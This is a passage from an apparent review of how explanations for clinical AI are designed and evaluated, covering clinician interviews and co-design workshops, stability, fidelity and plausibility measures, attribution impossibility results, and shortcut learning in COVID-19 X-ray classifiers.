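Sporsem and colleagues interpret their result using the evaluative AI framework. Miller (2023) introduces it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Such software gives little help to a doctor who disagrees with its recommendation, because the explanation only supports the recommended option.

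Miller gives the example of software for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, without picking one. The doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the evidence in favour is the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against is its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma before deciding. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

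For the ward patient whose asthma drug has raised their lactate, software of this kind might list sepsis and a drug effect as possibilities. High lactate fits both. A recent dose supports a drug effect, and low blood pressure counts against it. The doctor would see that the high lactate may have an innocent cause, which a ranked list with lactate at the top does not show.

This takes more effort than accepting or rejecting one answer, so Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. A nurse with two minutes and six patients does not have that time. Sporsem and colleagues add that replaying videos slows clinicians down, so a hospital that buys the software to save time may not save any.

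Experiments have given conflicting results. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked laypeople to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median, based on 20 personal characteristics. One group had no help. The others saw a recommendation, evidence for and against, both, or evidence only when they clicked for it. The last of these, the evaluative version, did not lead to significantly better estimates, and participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) in which people classified house prices from six features, and evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions and took no extra time.

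Neither experiment involved clinicians making clinical decisions. The Norwegian clinicians did engage with the evidence, but there were only three of them and a researcher was watching. Unlike Miller's design, their software gave a single overall risk and no evidence for alternatives. Its success therefore doesn't show that withholding a recommendation helps. The clinicians may have benefited simply from forming their own view first.

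### Where developers and clinicians differ

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, found a similar gap at a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. Clinicians and developers there spent about a year designing software that predicts whether a patient with bleeding around the brain will develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain, within 48 hours. The study reports 112 participants: 95 clinicians in a survey, six people in a focus group and 11 in interviews, though anyone who took part twice may be counted twice. The findings about developers come from only four participants.

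The two groups wanted explanations for different purposes. The developers wanted clinicians to understand the model, so they displayed Shapley values. One senior physician accepted the list of fixed risk factors from admission but rejected the heatmap of changing laboratory values, saying "I am not a mathematician". This physician wanted to know whether the result made clinical sense, including what staff had done on the day the risk peaked and whether the patient had actually developed the condition.

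Developers regarded the data as the most reliable guide, while clinicians gave more weight to examining the patient, since the software cannot detect that a patient can no longer move an arm. Developers also hoped the model would discover new patterns, but clinicians trusted it only when it relied on established knowledge. One doctor doubted a prediction because it was based partly on a high white blood cell count, which the doctor did not know to be linked to the predicted outcome.

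This last difference shows the risk of giving clinicians only the explanations they find convincing. If developers showed only familiar factors, the display would be easier to trust, but it would hide new discoveries and faults in the model. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis warning system that gained clinicians' trust only when its alerts came after the symptoms, which defeats much of the purpose of a warning.

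In the Netherlands, Mingels and Penders (2026) used social theory to reanalyse interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their existing work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians' needs also varied with their roles, and they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty. An explanation display can't provide that support, so a hospital may also need a procedure for handling these problems. The sample was small, but the results are consistent with the Zurich findings.

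Clinicians also differ in what they need explained. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that an endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses, while a pathologist may need evidence traceable to the tissue. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, supports the view of Amann and colleagues that explanations matter most when software and clinician disagree. A developer who tests a display only on cases where the two agree may learn little, as the Norwegian team did from infant 1.

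### Interviews, prototypes, observation and co-design

Developers have several ways to find out what to put in a requirement, but few hospital projects use them early. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025) identifies 11 studies in which health professionals helped to develop explainable AI for hospitals. Most used interviews or focus groups. Only four involved the professionals before the design began, and two of those consulted just two people at that stage. Only four compared explanation techniques. In one of these, researchers showed 21 physicians and nurses five displays and learned, for example, that they wanted risk shown as a percentage.

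Interviews are the easiest method to arrange. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked what explainability meant to each clinician, then described a situation, such as an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient the clinician had not been worried about, and asked how the clinician would check the prediction. The clinicians wanted to see the inputs behind the prediction, a measure of certainty and steps they could take. They thought seeing similar past patients might help with diagnosis but not in the rush of intensive or emergency care.

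Obaidi and colleagues (2025), whom Sporsem and colleagues cite, found interviews more efficient than focus groups or surveys but did not compare interviews with observation. Interviews failed in Trondheim, where clinicians had to imagine software unlike anything they had used. A concrete alarm may be easier to discuss.

A prototype lets people react to a system instead of having to imagine it. In Zurich, seven clinicians used one while saying aloud what they made of each part of the screen. The Norwegian team went further by putting a minimal version into the clinic and changing it after each infant. They also watched how the clinicians worked without it and found that they habitually replayed clips, which no clinician had mentioned. This observation required days in a children's clinic, permission from its head and a researcher whom the staff accepted.

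In co-design, people from outside the development team help to shape the product. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) applied it to a South Korean tool that uses SHAP to show which genes raise a person's inherited risk of type 2 diabetes. Experts in medicine, computer science, ethics, law and human rights wrote scenarios for the tool's use. Working groups then examined the scenarios, compared the problems they found with European guidelines for trustworthy AI, and combined the results into recommendations. Such a panel can foresee legal and ethical problems, but its predictions of how patients will react still need checking with patients.

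Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, brought these groups together at Geneva University Hospitals for six workshops of about an hour, each building on the one before. They selected 31 of 44 volunteers, including 11 health professionals, four software developers, three medical students and six patient, parent or caregiver partners. Four more people joined later, and between 20 and 29 attended each workshop.

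| Workshop | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | Answered seven open questions on sticky notes, with no briefing | 275 comments under ten themes |
| 2. Priorities | Sorted 26 possible measures by importance | 84% called human review of automated decisions essential; 68% said the same of explaining the determining factors |
| 3. Thresholds | Rated the risk of five uses of AI and the least transparency they would accept, from 1 to 10 | Demands rose as AI came closer to deciding treatment |
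| 4. Briefing | Heard a talk of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits, then rated again | Average ratings for each use moved by 0.25 points at most |
| 5. Law | Put questions to lawyers about liability, consent and other matters | Legal limits for the proposals |
| 6. Solutions | Judged concrete proposals in eight small groups | Of 151 judgements, 79 accepted a proposal unchanged, 44 called for discussion, 26 for rework and two rejected it |

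The participants' highest priority was being able to ask a person to review the decision, not getting an explanation. A team that had asked only which display people preferred would have missed this. The percentages come from volunteers at one hospital, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues recommend reusing the procedure, not the numbers.

### Whether stated preferences are a good guide

There is strong evidence that what people say they want is a poor guide to what helps them. The Zurich clinicians agreed that explainability was important, then found Shapley values unhelpful when they saw them in the prototype. Miller describes experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, yet they liked that version least. In Geneva, 13 of 29 participants had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important. Preferences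 can also depend on the question. Hekler and Buettner (2026) report in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that patients ranked explainability above accuracy in one study and below it in another.

Miller's case for evaluative AI begins with a talk at which only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster to Prudence. A year later, Kornowicz found no benefit from a Prudence-like design, which shows that people's preference for a design is little evidence that it helps them. An appealing explanation can also encourage over-reliance, a problem that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox".

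The objection applies more to some answers than to others. Nurses know what they did after the last alarm, how long they had and which reading they doubted. They are much less reliable about whether a display they have never used would improve their decisions. Developers can use the first kind of answer to fill in the group, situation and purpose in a requirement. The second kind gives them a design to try, but they still need to measure what happens when nurses use it. Bjelogrlic and colleagues accept that their thresholds are stated preferences, and they plan to measure how far people rely on the tools once the accepted solutions are in place.

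Observation does not fully solve the problem, because clinicians who keep returning to a graph may trust it without deciding any better. Preferences also matter for reasons other than accuracy. Clinicians may ignore a display they dislike, however well it performed in a trial. If patients want a person to review a decision about their care, a hospital cannot dismiss that wish just because the software makes fewer mistakes.

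## Testing the explanation itself: stability, fidelity and plausibility

Developers can find many bad explanations before showing them to anybody, using only stored patient data, the model and, for plausibility, annotations from experts. They measure stability by comparing an explanation with the explanation of a nearly identical input, fidelity by comparing it with what the model does, and plausibility by comparing it with what a knowledgeable person would have pointed to.

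An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A method that highlighted the centre of every scan, whatever the model did, would produce perfectly stable heatmaps. They would look plausible whenever a lesion lay in the middle, but they would contain no information about the model.

Published scores are hard to compare because authors use different names for the same property. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, treats "coherence" and "comprehensibility" as other authors' terms for roughly the same property as plausibility. "Consistency" is the most confusing term because some authors use it for stability and others for agreement between two explanation methods.

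### Measuring stability

To test stability, developers change an input in a way that should not matter, run the explanation method again and score how similar the two explanations are. For a scan, the change might be a little noise or a slight rotation, as if the patient had moved. One common score is overlap, the number of pixels highlighted in both explanations divided by the number highlighted in either. If a heatmap highlights 200 pixels before the change and 200 after it, with 150 in common, the overlap is 150/250 = 0.60. Other scores compare the whole map, for example by averaging the squared difference at each pixel.

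Developers can add up how far each share in a list of attributions moved. Suppose the laboratory rounds a result differently, and lactate's share falls from 0.30 to 0.26 while blood pressure's rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The total change is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which changes to the input are harmless. Rotating a chest X-ray by two degrees is harmless, but mirroring it puts the heart on the wrong side. Developers also have to check whether the model's output changed. If a slight rotation raises the predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.60, the model is unstable, and an explanation that changed with the output may be accurate.

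Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measured stability on four public health datasets with between 520 and 26,284 records. They trained a random forest and explained its predictions with LIME and SHAP, then added a tiny amount of random noise to each record and generated the explanations again. LIME's attributions moved by a total of 0.042 to 0.067 on average, depending on the dataset, and SHAP's by 0.0002 to 0.013. Some of LIME's movement may come from the random copies it makes of each record. The noise was also unrealistic because it altered coded categories as well as measurements, so a value of 1 for a patient's sex might become 1.01. Qureshi and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as evidence of stability under realistic differences between patients.

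### Measuring fidelity by deleting inputs

Fidelity is harder to measure because developers rarely have a correct explanation to compare with. Instead, they work out what would follow if the explanation were correct and check whether it does.

A deletion test measures how much the output changes when an input is removed. For the ward patient with both signs, removing high lactate lowers the risk by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, and removing low blood pressure lowers it by 0.30, to 0.30. The attributions were 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for blood pressure, so the order matches. The falls are larger than the attributions only because each fall includes all of the extra 0.20 for the combination of signs, which the Shapley rule splits between them.

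Removing one input at a time can mislead when inputs can stand in for each other. Suppose another model raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.60 if a patient has high lactate, low blood pressure or both. For a patient with both, removing either input alone leaves the risk at 0.60, so a developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Developers can avoid this mistake by removing inputs cumulatively, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and measuring how fast the output falls.

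Developers also have to replace whatever they remove. A normal value is an obvious replacement for a lactate result, but scans have no equivalent. A black square over a lesion produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because of the square rather than because the lesion is gone. Masking areas of the same size elsewhere in the scan gives developers a comparison but does not remove the problem.

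### Measuring fidelity by scrambling the model

If a heatmap describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output end, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals.

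The maps changed substantially for plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and for GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random, so a developer could not use those maps to find a fault in what the model had learned.

Looking at the maps was not enough to detect the problem. For some methods that multiply sensitivity by the pixel's own value, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, because the input image shows through the multiplication. A numerical comparison showed that the pattern of pixels counting for and against the classification had stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the randomising began. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without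 a trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. A heatmap that neatly traces a patient's lungs could likewise be following edges in the image without reflecting what the model has learned.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks could not learn the real relationship between images and labels, yet the Guided BackProp maps still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. The researchers compare this to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanation stays the same, it does not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

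*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images used. When a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images with more than one object and trained separate models to recognise different ones. Guided BackProp passed the test on these images. A hospital vendor should run the test on its own model and its own kind of scan, since a pass or failure on everyday photographs may not hold for its scans.

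Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because it shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. A method that turned those weights into a meaningless pattern would pass too.

### Measuring fidelity against a known answer

Developers can get closer to knowing the correct explanation by testing a method on a model whose workings they already understand. If a small decision tree never uses age, an explanation that attributes much of its prediction to age is wrong. The images with several objects serve a similar purpose, because the researchers chose which object each model had to recognise. However, a method that describes a small tree well may describe a deep network badly.

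Another approach is to check how closely an explanation reproduces the model's output. Qureshi and colleagues subtracted the gap between the two from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. SHAP scored 1.000 on all four datasets and LIME between 0.79 and 0.89. LIME's small linear model also led to the same yes-or-no prediction as the random forest for 92% to 98% of patients on three datasets. On the fourth, which concerns diabetic eye disease, the predictions matched for only 54% of patients, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

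SHAP's perfect score means much less than it seems to, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge. SHAP's shares add up to the output by construction. If a faulty program swapped the ward patient's shares, giving lactate 0.20 and blood pressure 0.30, they would still add up to 0.60 with the starting risk of 0.10. The score would still be 1 even though the order is wrong, but a deletion test would catch the error.

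### Measuring plausibility

For scans, developers usually measure plausibility as the overlap between the heatmap and the area an expert marked. If the heatmap highlights 200 pixels, the marked lesion covers 100 and they share 60, the two areas together cover 200 + 100 − 60 = 240 pixels, and the overlap is 60/240 = 0.25.

The same heatmap can score better or worse on another measure. It covers 60% of the lesion, but only 30% of the highlighted area lies inside the lesion. A large highlight also lowers the overlap score, so a map that highlighted 200 pixels, including all 100 in the lesion, would score only 100/200 = 0.50. Developers choose how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted, and that choice can change the score without changing the explanation.

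A model may score poorly against an expert's marks on an image and still be reasonable, because radiologists also look at the tissue around a lesion. For patient records, developers can compare the highest-ranked inputs with established risk factors or with a ranking from clinicians.

### The FDA scientists' framework

Four scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have combined these measures into one procedure for medical imaging. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) uses four criteria: consistency (its word for stability), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Developers can measure the first three on existing data, but usefulness requires a study with medical professionals. The paper gives its authors' views and is not FDA policy.

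The results go on an explainability card with a descriptive and a quantitative part.

| Part of the card | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Overview | The method's name, type, reference and software version |
| Context of use | The audience, the task and the model |
| Limitations and recommendations | The method's assumptions, known failures and advice on using it |
| Validation setting | How the developer tested the explanation, including any user studies |
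| Quantitative part | Results for the four criteria, with the measures used |

The context of use covers much of what an explanation requirement contains, so a developer who has written the first can copy most of it into the second. The entry for known failures could be the most valuable to a hospital, because they don't show up in average scores. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks and expect developers to choose and justify thresholds for each use. This makes sense given how much imaging tasks differ, but it also allows a developer to choose a threshold after seeing the score.

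To show how the framework works, the researchers tested two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. With synthetic images, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone to X-rays. The model was a lesion-detection network trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius. They tested it on lesions of 5 mm radius so that it would make some mistakes.

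Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns of activity inside the network. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures how the prediction changes.

To test stability, the researchers varied the dose and rotated the images. The similarity scores fluctuated noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed steady. They conclude that heatmaps can be unreliable under subtle changes, but the evidence is not conclusive. Accuracy across 150 images can stay the same while the outputs for individual images change, and the heatmaps for those images should then change too. One of their illustrations also uses a rotation of 50 degrees, which is not a subtle change.

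Ablation CAM was significantly more plausible than Eigen CAM. The 2025 preprint of *Evaluating Explainability* attributes Eigen CAM's lower score to its broad summary of the image, which may miss a small lesion.

One fidelity test randomised the model's weights, and another masked the area that each heatmap highlighted most. Masking the area that Ablation CAM highlighted reduced the model's accuracy, while masking Eigen CAM's area left it largely intact. This is good evidence that Ablation CAM had found something the model used. The study's illustration of high fidelity is less convincing, because masking changed the heatmap a lot but did not change the model's prediction. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction counts against the original heatmap.

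The scientists did not test whether either heatmap would help a radiologist, and the experiment does not show how either method performs on real patients. They plan to apply the framework to clinical data later.

### Whether plausibility should come before fidelity

Lago and colleagues want developers to test explanations in a fixed order: stability, plausibility, fidelity and then usefulness. Only explanations that pass the first three tests go on to clinicians. They check plausibility early because an explanation that does not fit a human perspective may lack meaningful insight, "regardless of its connection to the model's internal mechanisms". Screening also saves clinicians from evaluating poor or misleading explanations.

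Lago and colleagues give the example of a model that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this background has high fidelity and low plausibility, which is why they say developers should measure the two separately. But if the model does this on most images and plausibility is tested first, the heatmap method will fail and never reach the fidelity test. The COVID-19 models that relied on the letter marking the right side of an X-ray had the same kind of flaw. A heatmap that exposes such a model is faithful, implausible and very valuable, but a developer who strictly follows this order might replace the heatmap method and keep the model.

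Saving effort is a good reason to leave studies with clinicians until last. It is also a reason to test fidelity before plausibility, because fidelity tests need only the model and some images, while plausibility tests need experts to mark lesions.

The better defence of the order is that Lago and colleagues write for clinicians who use a finished product, not for developers looking for faults, and a doctor can do little with a heatmap that makes no medical sense. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) similarly treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation, and understanding as a prerequisite for usefulness.

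Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that plausibility can make an explanation easier to understand but isn't necessary for understanding it. In their example, a heatmap for a model that tells bees from flies highlights the flower instead of the insect, which puzzles the viewer. If a line of text adds that the model used the flower, anyone can understand the explanation, although no entomologist would accept the flower as a reason for the classification.

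They also argue that human reasons are the wrong standard for judging explanations. Developers can test a diagnostic model against experts because the model is supposed to reach the experts' answer. But an explanation method is supposed to show how the model reached its answer, and the model may not reason as people do. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about every measure that scores agreement with human knowledge. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), some researchers conclude that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable really tests the model's accuracy.

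Plausibility may be weaker evidence still, because an explanation can look sensible even when the model performs poorly. One of the models Qureshi and colleagues trained, a neural network called TabNet, classified only 43% of breast tumours correctly, yet its most influential inputs were sensible, such as the tumour cells' area and concavity. All 30 inputs in that dataset describe cell nuclei, so almost any explanation would have looked medically reasonable.

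Jin and colleagues worry most that plausible explanations make wrong predictions more convincing. They reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans using an AI model and its heatmaps. The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. Higher ratings were still associated with agreement after the researchers adjusted for scan difficulty. This evidence is indirect, because a surgeon who agreed with the model may have reached the same grade independently.

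Jin and colleagues then compared 16 heatmap methods on the brain tumour task. The more plausible a method's heatmaps were on average, the more often it gave a plausible heatmap for a wrong prediction. This is partly expected, because a method that always highlights the tumour will also do so when the model gets the grade wrong. The methods also differed in fidelity, and Jin and colleagues accept that the pattern might not hold among faithful methods alone. The result is still a strong argument against choosing the method with the highest average plausibility.

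They also prove that plausible explanations cannot make a doctor and a model together more accurate than the better of the two alone if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. The proof assumes that the doctor either accepts the model's answer or decides alone. Suppose the model is right for 80% of patients and the doctor for 70%, and the doctor accepts 90% of the model's answers whether they are right or wrong. Together they are right for 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% of patients. Accepting every answer would give 80%, the most they can reach this way.

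The result changes if explanations look less plausible when the model is wrong. If the doctor accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, and is still right 70% of the time when deciding alone, the total is

0.80 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70) + 0.20 × (0.60 × 0.70) = 0.86.

For this reason, Jin and colleagues still want developers to consider plausibility, by measuring whether it correlates with the model's correctness. In their earlier work on 16 methods for brain tumours, that correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

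Their argument is stronger than the case for the FDA scientists' order, so developers should test fidelity first. If a faithful explanation is implausible, the model may have a fault or may have picked up a pattern that doctors have missed. If an implausible explanation is also unfaithful, developers can discard it without taking it as evidence of a fault in the model. Lago and colleagues could adopt this change without altering the rest of the framework.

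### When explanation methods disagree

Researchers use the term "disagreement problem" for conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Qureshi and colleagues compared how LIME and SHAP ranked the five most important inputs for each patient. They scored agreement from 1 for identical rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for opposite ones. The average score was 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease. On the last two datasets, a doctor who switched methods would often see a different list of reasons for the same prediction.

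Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose LIME explains the ward patient's prediction and gives nearly all the weight to the patient's own record and the two copies with one sign removed. The linear model that fits these three records gives lactate 0.40 and blood pressure 0.30, whereas SHAP gives 0.30 and 0.20. Both results are valid, because LIME describes what happens if one sign disappears, while SHAP divides up the whole rise from the baseline. LIME's linear model would predict an impossible risk of 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.30 = −0.10 for a patient with neither sign, because it describes only records close to this one. Both methods rank lactate first here, but with more inputs the rankings can differ too.

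Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, and disagreement does not prove that one is wrong. LIME's low fidelity on the eye disease data is a reason to distrust it there, but the disagreement alone would not show which method was at fault. Developers can choose between methods only after specifying what the reader needs to know, as an explanation requirement does. A nurse who wants to know what would happen if one reading were normal needs something closer to LIME's answer in this example.

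### What no ranking or attribution can guarantee

Some limits on explanations remain however well developers design their methods. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved one such limit on ranking the inputs of a whole model, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The limit applies when inputs are correlated, as clinical measurements often are. For example, creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so a model can rely mainly on either and predict about equally well. Random choices during training may decide which one it relies on.

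Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on creatinine and another produces one that relies more on urea. A faithful ranking has to put creatinine first for the first model and urea first for the second. A stable ranking, which Caraker and colleagues define as one that survives retraining, has to be the same for both. A ranking therefore can't be both faithful and stable unless it ties the two features, and then it is no longer a complete ranking.

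In one study, rankings of inputs by importance were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. The researchers propose training many models and averaging the attributions. They report that with at least 25 models, the order of two inputs flips less than 1% of the time, and equally important inputs come out as ties. Hospitals should be careful with this remedy, because an average over 25 models may not describe the model the ward uses. It makes most sense if the ward's software also averages those models' predictions.

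The theorem matters when a vendor retrains the software. The list of important inputs may then change even though the predictions are just as good, and staff could mistake the change for a discovery about patients. The theorem does not mean that SHAP misdescribes any single model, and it does not concern the explanation of one patient's prediction by a fixed version of the software.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that does apply to individual predictions. The ward model and the alternative without an interaction illustrate the idea.

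| Patient with both signs | Ward model | Model without an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attribution to lactate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attribution to blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Risk if lactate were normal | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Risk if blood pressure were normal | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Someone who saw only the attributions could not tell which model produced them, and so could not say what the risk would be with a normal reading. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens for every method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The first is that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The second is that when a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

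Suppose a model uses only the lactate level and predicts an average risk of 0.30 across the ward. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.30, lactate gets an attribution of 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Yet the predicted risk might rise steeply if this patient's lactate rose slightly, or it might not change at all. A developer can give the model either behaviour near this patient's lactate level and adjust its predictions at other levels to keep the average at 0.30. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the input, and a positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the predicted risk.

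The theorem puts this in terms of a test. Suppose developers want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, and they decide from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is their chance of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is their chance of correctly finding none. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

in the worst case. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution offers no guarantee of doing better.

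A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten neural networks on each, shifted individual inputs up and down by up to a tenth of their range, and compared the real changes in output with the changes implied by the attributions. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing. On simple tables, gradients and LIME could do better, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. These experiments tested small changes near one example. SHAP can still correctly show how a prediction differs from the average and how its own rule divides that difference among the inputs.

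Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Developers can alter the watermark to see whether the output changes. If a nurse wants to know the ward patient's risk with a normal blood pressure, the software can rerun the model with that value and display 0.30. This works best for a few specific questions. The Danish early warning system has 33 inputs, which make 528 pairs to alter, and some altered records would describe patients who could not exist.

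## Whether explanations help developers find faults

Developers can rerun a model, edit its inputs and retrain it, so they are better placed than anyone else to act on an explanation. An explanation method helps them if a team that uses it finds more real faults than a team without it, raises fewer false alarms, and ends up with a repaired model that does better on new patients. A method can meet only some of these criteria. Suppose two teams each examine 40 models, of which 20 have a fault. The team without explanations flags 8 faulty models and 2 healthy ones. The team with explanations flags 14 faulty models and 9 healthy ones, so it finds 6 more faults but also wrongly flags 7 more healthy models. Whether the extra faults found justify the extra false alarms depends on how quickly the team can confirm that a flagged model is healthy.

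### Shortcuts

Much of the research concerns one kind of fault, the shortcut, in which a model relies on a signal that is correlated with the disease in the training data but has no medical meaning. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one, and a model can score well by detecting the drain. It may then miss patients who haven't had treatment yet. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also mentions the marks that surgeons draw on skin and the make of an MRI scanner. The same research group had earlier found that models for detecting Alzheimer's disease used shortcuts that people can't see, namely cues in the scan to a patient's sex and race.

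A shortcut, such as the patient identification numbers that Ribeiro and colleagues described, doesn't lower a model's accuracy on test data from the same source. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that models that rely on shortcuts are common in medicine.

### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the way many teams were then training software to detect COVID-19. The positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The software could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, to predict the diagnosis.

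The models did well on held-back images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays.

This outside test showed that something was wrong but not what. Heatmaps suggested possible causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image's borders.

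Finally, they edited the X-rays, swapping the side markers of one positive and one negative image. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log-odds), and the positive image's odds fell by a factor of about 280. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the odds sharply.

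A developer with only the heatmaps might have opened a few that highlighted the lungs and missed the problem. Even one who noticed the markers would not have known how much accuracy depended on them. The outside test could also have misled developers, because patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in Spain much as they did in the first collection. Some of the performance that remained in that test may have come from positioning. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing at other hospitals may not be enough, because a shortcut can work there as well.

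That is a good argument for looking inside the model, but the study doesn't show that explanations were necessary. When the researchers averaged all the images in each collection, the differences in markers and borders were visible without any explanation method. Another team tested datasets directly in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, using models that each detect one property, such as sharpness, to check whether that property alone could separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast could each do so in a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, because such a test finds only the properties that someone thought to check.

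### Faults that nobody mentioned

DeGrave's team suspected the data before looking at any heatmaps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when a developer has no such suspicion. They planted the faults themselves. In one dataset, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. In others, they used stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

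To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other groups. They called the model faulty if it then reassigned more than 85% of these images to the group associated with the signal, and healthy if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

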